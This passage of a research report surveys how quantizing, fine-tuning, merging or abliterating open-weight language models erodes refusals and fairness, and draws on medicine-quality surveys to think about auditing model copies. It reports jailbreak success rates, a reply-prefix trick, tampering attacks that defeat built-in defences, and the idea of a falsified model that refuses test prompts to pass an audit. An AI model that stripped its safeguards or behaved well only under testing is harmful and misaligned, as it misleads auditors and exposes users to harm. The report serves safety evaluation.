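The models' choices were partly random, so any repeat of the test would produce a few new stereotyped answers by chance. The 8-bit column suggests that chance accounts for less than one percentage point, so most of the increase at 3 bits must have another cause. The average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%, which suggests that the models became less likely to withhold judgement.

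Compression raised the overall share of stereotyped answers from 17.5% to 24.2%. Some questions changed for the better, but more changed for the worse. On questions where the uncompressed models had always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit copies did so only about 71% of the time. In the 3-bit Mistral copy, there was little sign of the problem in the usual quality measure, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and rose by only 10%.

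Multiple-choice tests may miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. Ferrara tested a Qwen model with 27 billion weights in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. At every level of compression, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased multiple-choice answer about 97% of the time. But an independent AI judge found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of its answers to open-ended questions.

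Whether compression caused those stereotypes is less clear. The independent judge found them in 24% of answers from the 4-bit copy and 27% from a 1-bit copy, a small difference, and its scores did not include the uncompressed model. A smaller judge from the Qwen family found a steady rise, but only from 4% to 8%. On a second set of open-ended tests, both judges found more bias at a nominal 2 bits than at 4. Ferrara treats the rise with compression as provisional. The 1-bit model was also a separate build designed for very low precision, so its steady refusal rate is weak evidence of how ordinary rounding to one bit would affect refusals.

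### Languages other than English

A quantized copy can seem safe in English but be noticeably less safe in another language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same kinds of harmful request in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and version | English | Korean | Arabic |
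|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |

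In English, the Qwen and Gemma copies were about as safe as their originals. In Korean and Arabic, all six copies were less safe, by up to 17 points. The GPTQ copy of Qwen lost 9.1 points in Arabic but only 0.1 in English, so testing only in English can miss such losses. Copies made with two 8-bit methods generally stayed closer to the originals.

Al Hakim and colleagues counted irrelevant or nonsensical replies as neither safe nor harmful, so some of the drop in safe replies may reflect a loss of competence. That is especially likely for the GPTQ copy of Llama, whose accuracy on an English multiple-choice safety test fell from 77% to 35%.

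Differences between languages in the original models are often larger than the effect of quantization. The original Llama model gave safe replies to 83% of the English requests but only 15% of the Korean ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes the same problem in languages with little training data, where models often answer harmful requests while still handling harmless ones. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the models often failed to act on the distinction.

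*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports weak performance in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi, including repetition and invented content, though performance in Swahili was somewhat better. It did not examine quantization, and Al Hakim and colleagues did not test refusals in any of these four languages. A quantized copy could do worse in them than in Arabic, or the original model could have little safety behaviour for quantization to remove.

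Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to remedy this by keeping the weights most important for safety and fairness at full precision and quantizing the rest with AWQ. The share of safe replies from Llama in Arabic rose to 89%, far above even the original model's. But the main version of this method kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, so the resulting file would average about 11 bits per weight, which defeats much of the purpose of quantizing a model for a cheap phone.

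### Why audits reach different results

Two large audits of AWQ seem to disagree. Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ copies. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models and found that seven had the same or a lower attack success rate after 4-bit AWQ. SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, deteriorated most clearly. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5% of the time before quantization and 36.0% after.

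The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement. A small change is enough to make a model comply if it only just refused before, but results also differed for the same model, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy fell by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant shift. Kadadekar measured refusals of direct harmful requests, whereas Kaya measured compliance with jailbreaks. The two copies may also have differed, because the result of AWQ depends on the software and sample text used.

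Results can also differ between quantization schemes within a single audit. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% under plain 4-bit quantization and fell to 11.0% under AWQ. The changes were 13 and 11 prompts out of 300, so either could be partly chance. On a separate test of willingness to deceive, where many requests were morally ambiguous, plain 4-bit quantization raised compliance by 11 percentage points.

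Results also depend heavily on how testers decide what counts as a refusal. For one of Kadadekar's Q4_K_M copies, the refusal rate measured by searching for typical refusal phrases differed from the AI judge's by 65 percentage points. Agnihotri and colleagues used two AI judges on similar sets of prompts, and the uncompressed Qwen3-4B complied 15% of the time according to one and 36% according to the other. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that, on some datasets, only 40 to 55% of the bias changes flagged by a widely used judge were real.

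Incoherent replies are particularly hard to score. With plain 4-bit quantization, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights appeared to comply with 78% of harmful requests, up from 57%. But Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive. Asked for an insult, the model gave a repetitive reply about "insinuating". An audit will make a broken copy look dangerous if it scores such replies as compliance, or safe if it scores them as refusals.

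Test results can depend on the prompts even when the model, file and judge stay the same. Llama's 10-point drop in Kaya's jailbreak test disappeared when Kaya started each reply with "Sure, here is". An auditor who used only that version of the test would have reported no change.

Finally, a model may answer the same request differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model refused a prompt in some runs but not in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on 5% of prompts at the least random sampling setting and 24% at a much more random one. Even without random sampling, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts for Kaya's 8-bit copies, though the overall rate did not change significantly. A few cases where a copy answers a request that its original refused therefore prove very little.

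### What small-model studies cannot show

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, partly because small models take less computing power to test. Kaya's experiments took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Small models are also the ones that fit on cheap phones, so the results apply directly to much of the use in poorer markets. The results apply less reliably to the larger models that a hospital or ministry might run on a server.

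Larger models may tolerate rounding better. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models lose less general quality, while small models trained on a great deal of text lose more. The steady refusal rates Ferrara reported in the 27-billion-weight model fit that pattern. But general quality has been a poor guide to refusals in small models, and one large model is not enough to establish a rule.

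Results at 4 bits may not hold at 2. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that errors at 4 bits usually build up while the model's computation stays intact, whereas at 2 bits the computation often breaks down. A large model compressed to very few bits to fit on a small device may therefore fail in a different way from the models in the 4-bit studies.

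Large models can lose refusals through another kind of compression, quantization of the KV cache. This cache is the model's working memory of the conversation, and the program running the model can store it with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Because the compression is set in the program, checking the model file would not reveal it.

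None of these experiments measured how much harm results when a quantized model answers a request that the original would have refused. A one-billion-parameter model that stops refusing may give instructions too muddled to follow. A much larger model could do more damage even if its refusal rate fell by only a few percentage points, because its answers are more likely to work.

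## What fine-tuning and merging do to safety behaviour

People usually fine-tune a model to make it better at a task such as medical assistance or coding, and give little thought to its refusals. The training can weaken those refusals even when every example is harmless. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's refusals, and the subject of the training data does not reliably predict how large it will be.

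### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

During fine-tuning, a program runs example conversations through the model and adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. If the examples are medical consultations in which every answer starts by helping, each adjustment makes a helpful opening slightly more likely, and none of the examples contains a refusal to counter this. A small shift in a reply's first few words can turn a refusal into a full answer.

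Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of what the weights encode. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training for an unrelated task easily overwrites this part. It also notes that this explanation is disputed, because a 2025 study could not cleanly separate the weight changes behind safety from those behind general ability. If that study is right, it will be hard to protect a model's refusals while training everything else.

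Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on typically has less than 1% as many weights as the model (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). Freezing the original weights does not protect the model's refusals, because the add-on changes the output of the layers it is attached to.

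In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on two harmless collections of general instructions, and both models then gave more harmful answers. In 2024, other researchers saw the same effect after training on school maths problems, and found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting weakened safety the most. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work and repeats the experiment on newer models.

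Researchers trained a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights and Mistral 7B on the same two collections of training data, five times each with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. After four passes through one collection, Llama complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

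Fraser and colleagues then used the same method to train Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage than training on answers written by people. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers rather than from retraining itself.

### Losses in controlled experiments

Seth and colleagues gave four models one pass of LoRA training on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of 16 cases. The table gives each model's original refusal rate and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

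| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on maths did little harm to any of the models, while fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot of harm to all four. The effect of code depended on the model. It left Qwen3 almost unchanged but cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78% to 14%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

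The team also fine-tuned the smaller Llama as a clinical assistant, using 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. The model began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that checked only medical accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

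A general safety test can also miss a loss of safety. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But on prompts about discriminatory lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify decisions rose from 67% to 96%. The original model had refused only 8% of those prompts, so fine-tuning worsened an existing weakness.

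### Fine-tunes that other people published

The researchers in those experiments fine-tuned the models themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face and found smaller average losses. Their safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model does not comply with, averaged over five tests. The original Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights scored 55.8. Eight related models scored 4.9 points lower on average, and their individual results ranged from a 17.5-point loss to a 6.2-point gain.

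The average depends heavily on two models. One, which lost 17.5 points, is the raw Llama model from before Meta's instruction and safety training. It is an ancestor of the original, not a fine-tune of it, and leaving it out reduces the mean loss to about 3.1 points. The other is a fine-tune that lost 14.2 points. The remaining six fine-tunes lost just over one point on average.

Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, favouring well-documented ones and deliberately including some unsafe ones, so their average is not an estimate for public fine-tunes in general. Their test may also have been insensitive, since a Llama model deliberately modified to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. This may be because every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Scoring was noisy too, as the three AI judges all agreed on only 22% of answers.

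Four derivatives of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights showed no average loss in safety score, because large changes cancelled out. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while a model trained to call software functions gained 18.5, but the rate at which the second model answered harmless prompts fell by almost 30 points. Over-refusal increased in all four models, by 20 points on average. A model that refuses more prompts of every kind gets a better safety score without becoming better at recognising harm.

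Han and Takahashi found no reliable way to identify the bad models without running these tests. Safety notes on a model's page were a poor guide to its results. They also compared the internal signal associated with refusal in each model with that in the original. In the coding model, the signal had barely changed despite the 13.5-point loss.

### Medical fine-tunes and risks other than refusal

A confident wrong answer from a medical assistant can hurt a patient even when the question is harmless. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5 for risky language, such as telling a patient to change a dose. All six models averaged between 1.2 and 1.5, so medical training made little difference to the total risk.

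The kind of risk did change. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, whose makers continued the basic text-prediction training on medical text, gave less risky advice about high-alert drugs such as insulin but made more overconfident claims. Med42, which its makers trained on clinical instructions, gave less risky advice about doses and did not become more overconfident.

Doshi had only three pairs of models, and in one pair the medical model came from a different base model, so the study cannot show which kind of training is safer. The judges also agreed least about high-alert drugs and overconfidence, the two categories behind the main finding.

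Two other studies compared medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, used Japanese conversations in which a user works up to an unethical medical request over three messages. On a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10, the model with eight billion weights scored 5.60 before medical fine-tuning and 4.50 after, and the score of the one with 32 billion fell from 6.40 to 4.85. Medical models were also vulnerable in English, so the use of Japanese does not explain the weakness.

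*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested whether models keep to a correct assessment when a patient contradicts the evidence, for example by denying drinking when blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. Qwen3 8B reversed 27% of its correct assessments, and a medically fine-tuned version reversed 50% (14 of 28). A refusal test would not have revealed this, because the model has no reason to refuse in such a conversation.

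### Verdicts that depend on the benchmark and judge

The same fine-tuned model can look safer or less safe than its original, depending on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent.

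Judges can also disagree. As the smallest Llama model was trained further on general instructions, one AI judge detected fewer harmful answers while another detected more compliance. Both results could be right, since an answer can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous.

Some apparent increases in harmful behaviour have little to do with safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The most accurate version of that model had a measured harm rate of 49%, up from 27% before training.

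In these experiments, harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. Both models with eight billion weights ended close to their starting levels. Fraser and colleagues, using other data and a different judge, found no such recovery.

The clinical case is better supported than many of these results, because refusals fell on two benchmarks and the model gave real answers to questions about illegal drugs. A change of a few points on one benchmark is much weaker evidence, so the choice of benchmarks and judges has to be part of any test of equivalence.

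### Merged models

The simplest merge averages the weights of two models, so a weight of 0.20 in one and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.30. If one parent refuses harmful requests and the other does not, the merged model may behave like either parent or fall somewhere in between, and the parents' test results are not enough to predict which.

There is less evidence on merges than on fine-tunes. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that merging a model that has lost its safety training with a more capable one can produce a model that is capable and unsafe. Merging can also restore refusals, and one repair method described below uses it for this purpose.

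### Models whose refusals someone removed on purpose

By September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened a model's safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may still have their safeguards. The repositories had at least 43 million downloads in total, compared with 38 million for one popular Qwen model. Repositories from 20 accounts received 86% of the downloads.

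Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones. The modified and unmodified models were not matched pairs, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of the modifications, but it is much larger than most of the accidental losses.

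Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliteration is only one way of removing refusals, so this count is not directly comparable with Sokhansanj's total.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Repair methods are meant to restore refusals without repeating the whole safety training. One approach subtracts a model's weights without extra safety training from its weights with it, then adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned copy. If the extra training raised a weight by 0.05, a repair at one-fifth strength raises the same weight in the copy by 0.01.

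Seth and colleagues tried this on their clinical model. At one-fifth strength, it raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss. A second method, which merges in weights from a safety-trained model layer by layer, also reached 72.0% on HarmBench, did better on AdvBench, at 92.0%, and left medical accuracy slightly above the original's. Both repairs took less than five seconds.

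A badly adjusted repair can do more damage than the fine-tuning did. At full strength, the first method left the clinical model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its medical accuracy to 20.7%.

Han and Takahashi designed a safety patch that a developer can calculate once from the original model and add to any fine-tuned version of it. They compared it with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, and checked whether the repaired models still answered harmless prompts that sound alarming. Higher scores are better in both columns.

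| Models and repair | Safety score | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama derivatives, no repair | 50.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama, Han and Takahashi's patch | 59.3 | 27.9 |
| Llama, RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama, SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 |
| Qwen derivatives, no repair | 64.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen, Han and Takahashi's patch | 68.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, a stronger patch | 77.0 | 4.6 |

The stronger patch gave the Qwen models the best safety score in the table, but they refused more than 95% of the harmless prompts. SafetyLock nearly halved the share of harmless prompts that the Llama models answered. The gentler patch lowered that share by only about two points in these small models. In derivatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, it lowered the share by 7.6 points and raised safety by 5.6 points.

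RESTA improved both scores in the Llama models, but on the clinical model it raised HarmBench refusals by only 2.5 points and lowered AdvBench refusals by 5 points. A repair that works well on one fine-tuned model therefore still needs testing on others.

People can also try to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained add-on so that it interferes less with safety behaviour. It made the Llama models safer in most cases but usually less accurate. On science questions, harmful answers from the safest version of the smallest Llama fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. For Qwen3 8B on the same questions, SafeLoRA worsened both safety and accuracy.

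If a repair is part of the weights, an exact copy keeps it. Han and Takahashi's patch can also come as a separate small file, which the next uploader may leave out. Some other methods steer the model only while it runs, so their effect is lost when someone runs the model file in an ordinary program. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs last through further fine-tuning.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that repair and protected fine-tuning assume central control over the process. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers has that control, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't unless the law puts duties on the people who modify the model.

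### Training models to resist tampering

A developer can try to train the original model before release so that later changes do not remove its refusals. If this worked, every derivative would keep those refusals without anyone else's cooperation.

Built-in defences against tampering have mostly failed so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1, and counted only cases where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

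The defence that helped most against the worst attack lowered the harm score by 0.12. It also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering, so few people would use that model.

Defences may work better against accidental damage to safety behaviour than against deliberate attacks. One defence, CRL, reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Another, Booster, cut the score for one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 in a short training run with 2% harmful data, but it failed against a full-strength attack. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on ordinary records could benefit from such a defence even if it would not stop a determined attacker.

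This protection is part of the weights, so an exact copy keeps it. But no defence in these tests survived every later modification, and none was tested against quantization.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can reveal less if it loses its refusals. According to Michigan Public, early research suggests that removing material about biological weapons from training data makes a model less likely to provide harmful information.

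Of the three approaches, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most likely to survive copying. Quantizing a model, renaming it or removing its refusals adds no knowledge, so the copy still lacks that material. However, someone can fine-tune the copy on the missing material or merge it with a model that has learned it. A user can also supply the material by pasting documents into the prompt. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models, so their results do not show how much effort it takes to put the knowledge back.

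Filtering also does not prevent harm that requires no special knowledge. It would not have stopped the lending assistant from using sex or religion to justify decisions, or the medical model from backing down when a patient denied drinking.

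## How common poor copies are

Experiments on quantization and fine-tuning show how much safety behaviour a copy can lose, but not how many of the copies in use have lost it. Researchers have estimated how common poor-quality medicines are by buying medicines from ordinary sellers and testing them. Recent estimates of the share that fail range from 4.4% in Indonesia to 17.9% across Africa. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose and counted their samples, and anyone surveying AI models would have to make the same choices.

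### How researchers survey medicines

A survey starts with a list of the places where people get medicines. WHO's *Guidelines on the conduct of surveys of the quality of medicines* (2016) advise including unlicensed sellers, such as kiosks, street vendors and websites, as well as pharmacies and hospitals. If researchers visit only convenient outlets, they cannot generalise the results even to the rest of the country. Choosing outlets at random solves this but requires a complete list, which is hard to make when some sellers walk from street to street. In that case, the guidelines suggest first asking households where they get medicines, or listing the shops where street sellers buy their stock.

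Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues (2024), in *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, followed this approach in Indonesia. They picked seven areas, from Jakarta to remote rural districts, listed the outlets of each type and drew from the lists at random. They included doctors, midwives and small shops that sell prescription medicines without permission, and also bought from websites and apps.

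Mystery shoppers, trained to pose as ordinary customers so that sellers wouldn't hide their worst stock, did most of the buying. *On paper; in practice*, which draws on the same survey, reports that two shoppers visited each shop on different days, one asking for a "better quality" version of a medicine and the other for a "more affordable" one. In hospitals and health centres, the researchers collected samples openly.

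A laboratory then checked whether each sample contained the right ingredient in the right amount and whether it dissolved fast enough. For some medicines, it also checked that the tablets in a pack were alike. A tablet of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, had to contain between 90% and 110% of the amount on its label. A sample that failed any test counted as substandard. The researchers could not afford to test for impurities, which can be the most dangerous fault. Indonesia's regulator does not routinely test for them either, and it had missed lethal contaminants in children's syrups during its market checks.

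The last step is to weight the results by sales. Shoppers can't credibly ask a pharmacist which brands sell most, so they buy too many samples of rare brands and too few of common ones. Pisani and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each brand's share of the market by its share of the samples. If a brand made up 4% of the samples but 2% of sales, each of its samples counted as half.

### Failure rates in African studies

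*Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues, 2026) combined 123 studies of malaria medicines and medicines for mothers, babies and children. The studies covered 36,069 samples from 34 countries. The pooled failure rate was 17.9% (95% confidence interval 13.6% to 22.7%).

Substandard medicines (12.8%) were far more common than falsified ones (1.2%). The two figures do not add up to 17.9% because each comes from a separate statistical model. The real gap may be smaller, since Rusatira and colleagues counted a sample as substandard if a study described it only as "poor quality". Chemical tests also miss many falsified products. In Indonesia, manufacturers compared 578 samples with their production records and identified 21 as falsified, but 14 of those had passed every laboratory test. Most of the 21 had false expiry dates,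 probably because someone had repackaged genuine medicine to extend its shelf life. A safety test could likewise miss a falsified model that refuses the test requests as a genuine one would.

Failure rates vary widely around this average. The pooled rate was 5.2% in Tanzania and 29.3% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By type of medicine, 0.5% of HIV medicines failed and 43.9% of uterotonics, the drugs that prevent or treat heavy bleeding after childbirth. Results can vary just as much between studies of a single country. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* (Gabel, Lächele and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier Nigerian studies in which between 1.3% and 74% of samples were substandard.

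Some of this variation comes from the methods. Studies that used mystery shoppers found more failures, either because sellers did not suspect a check or because researchers tend to send shoppers to riskier outlets. Smaller studies also reported higher rates, which may mean that small surveys with unremarkable results are less likely to be published.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. In one large set of malaria studies, 12.1% of combination tablets failed when the acceptable range was 85% to 115% of the labelled dose. With a range of 90% to 110%, 30.6% of the same medicines would have failed. The failure rate in a survey of models would depend just as much on how large a fall in refusals counted as a failure.

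### How sales change the estimate

Pisani and colleagues tested 1,274 samples of five common medicines, and 8.2% failed. Weighting by sales lowered the figure to 4.4%. The raw figure exaggerated how much poor medicine people were buying because brands over-represented in the samples failed more often than under-represented ones (9.8% compared with 3.3%). The antibiotic cefixime had the highest failure rate in the survey and made up 15.3% of the samples but only 3.7% of sales. Unregulated online sellers supplied 14.6% of the samples but only 0.0022% of the market.

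Most failures were also narrow. After weighting, only 0.5% of medicines missed a limit by more than 10%.

Medicines failed equally often whether they were expensive or cheap, branded or unbranded, and sold by pharmacies or unlicensed shops, so buyers had no easily visible sign of quality. But the odds of failure were 2.2 times higher for samples from rural areas than for those bought in city outlets.

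Gabel and colleagues also found almost no difference between outlets in Nigeria, where about a quarter of samples failed whether they came from licensed suppliers or open medicine markets, although all four falsified samples came from the markets. But in *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases in Western Cameroon*, which also covered part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, 28.2% of samples from informal sellers failed, compared with 12.3% from other outlets. Only testing can show whether informal channels for AI models carry worse copies than official ones.

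Weighting by sales can raise the estimate as well as lower it. *Assessing the quality of amoxicillin in the private market in Indonesia* (Hasnida, Rahmi and colleagues, 2025) studied a single antibiotic and found that failing products made up a slightly larger share of sales than of samples. *The Quality of Medicines Used in Children* (Schiavetti, Wynendaele and colleagues, 2018) found that weighting had a much larger effect in Kinshasa, where it lowered the estimate.

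| Survey | Share of samples that failed | Share after weighting by sales |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, five medicines (Pisani and colleagues) | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Indonesia, amoxicillin tablets and capsules (Hasnida and colleagues) | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Kinshasa wholesalers, three medicines (Schiavetti and colleagues) | 27.2% | 1.3% |
| Kinshasa wholesalers, malaria powders only | 62.0% | 40.0% |

The Kinshasa average is low because paracetamol, which almost always passed after weighting, dominated sales. The figures imply that malaria powders made up less than 3% of total volume, so their failures hardly affected the average. A parent buying one for a sick child still had roughly a 40% chance of getting a bad one, though with so few products the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 72%.

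### What the figure of one in ten means

The World Health Organization (WHO) says at least one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified. The number comes from WHO's *A study on the public health and socioeconomic impact* (2017), which pooled 48,218 samples from 100 papers and a public database. About 10.5% of the samples from these countries failed. WHO calls this an "observed failure rate" and says a fully representative survey would not be feasible in most countries. The executive summary describes the study as "an advocacy document".

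The results from Indonesia and Kinshasa suggest that WHO's estimate of one in ten may overstate how often patients take poor-quality medicines. WHO did not weight the samples by sales, and Pisani and colleagues argue that many of the underlying surveys included too many obscure brands, as their own did. Almost two-thirds of the samples were malaria medicines, antibiotics or other anti-infectives, so the estimate is less informative about treatments for other conditions.

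WHO's estimate of the failure rate could also be too low. About 40% of the samples came from studies that used Minilab, a portable screening kit that misses many substandard medicines. Only 5.0% of those samples failed, compared with 15.6% in studies that used a more precise laboratory method. The failure rate was also higher for samples from randomly chosen outlets (19.5%) than for samples from outlets the researchers had picked (7.8%), and WHO could not explain why.

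One in ten is therefore a fair summary of what surveys have found in their samples, but it does not measure the share of doses that are bad. A later paper, *Medicine quality assessment in Nepal using semi randomised sampling*, reports that 10.0% of samples failed and describes this as in line with WHO's figure. This is also a share of samples, so it does not show how much bad medicine people take.

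The figures from Africa and Indonesia are also compatible, because they measure different things. Rusatira and colleagues estimated the average failure rate in studies of particular medicines, many of them done in countries with weak regulators. Pisani and colleagues estimated the share of sales of five medicines that failed in Indonesia, which has a large domestic industry and an active regulator whose own inspections had found a failure rate of about 4%. Neither result can replace WHO's figure for all poorer countries.

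Uncertainty about the failure rate also makes the cost uncertain. WHO still says that countries spend $30.5 billion a year on substandard and falsified products. That figure comes from the 2017 study, which multiplied total medicine sales by the unweighted failure rate. If weighting halved the rate everywhere, as it nearly did in Indonesia, the estimate would fall to about $15 billion.

### Weighting copies of models by downloads

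A survey of models can use downloads in place of sales. Suppose a hub has 100 repositories with derivatives of the same original, and people have downloaded them a million times in total. Testers find that 20 of the repositories fail a safety test, and those 20 account for 50,000 of the downloads. Exposure, the chance that a downloaded copy fails, is therefore 5%, even though 20% of the repositories fail.

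The formula from the Indonesian survey gives the same answer. The 20 failing repositories each make up 1% of the sample but average 0.25% of the downloads, so each counts as a quarter of a repository. Together they count as five out of a weighted total of 100.

Exposure can also be higher than the share of repositories that fail. If one more repository failed and it accounted for 30% of downloads, that share would rise only from 20% to 21%, but exposure would rise from 5% to 35%. Downloads on Hugging Face are so concentrated that a few popular files could determine a survey's result.

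Downloads measure use less well than sales do, since one downloaded model can serve thousands of people. Weighting copies by their number of conversations would be better, but nobody collects that number for models that run offline.

The malaria powders in Kinshasa show why a single overall figure can mislead. A survey might find that 2% of all downloads are of failing copies, even though half of the medical models in Swahili fail. Surveyors would need to report results separately for the languages and uses where a failure could do the most harm, and test enough copies in each group to estimate its failure rate.

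### Why weighting does not measure misuse

Weighting by downloads makes sense when people get copies with weak safeguards by accident. A parent who asks a phone about a child's fever has not chosen such a copy, and the chance of getting one depends on how widely these copies circulate. Harm should therefore rise roughly in line with exposure.

Someone who wants help with a crime can search for a model with its refusals removed, and they need only one. If that model has 0.01% of all downloads, a survey weighted by downloads would give it almost no weight, even though anyone who looks for it can find it. Reducing its share to 0.001% would barely reduce the risk. To judge misuse, a regulator would need to know how capable the most capable unguarded model is and how easily people can get it, and an average over all copies measures neither.

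This problem is rare in medicine surveys because hardly anyone deliberately buys a tablet that doesn't work. Even for falsified models, whose users are victims, weighting by downloads has limits. It works if the uploader is trying to trick anyone who downloads the file, but not if the uploader has altered a model to deceive one hospital or ministry, because a single download is then enough to do the damage.

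### What a survey of derivatives would need

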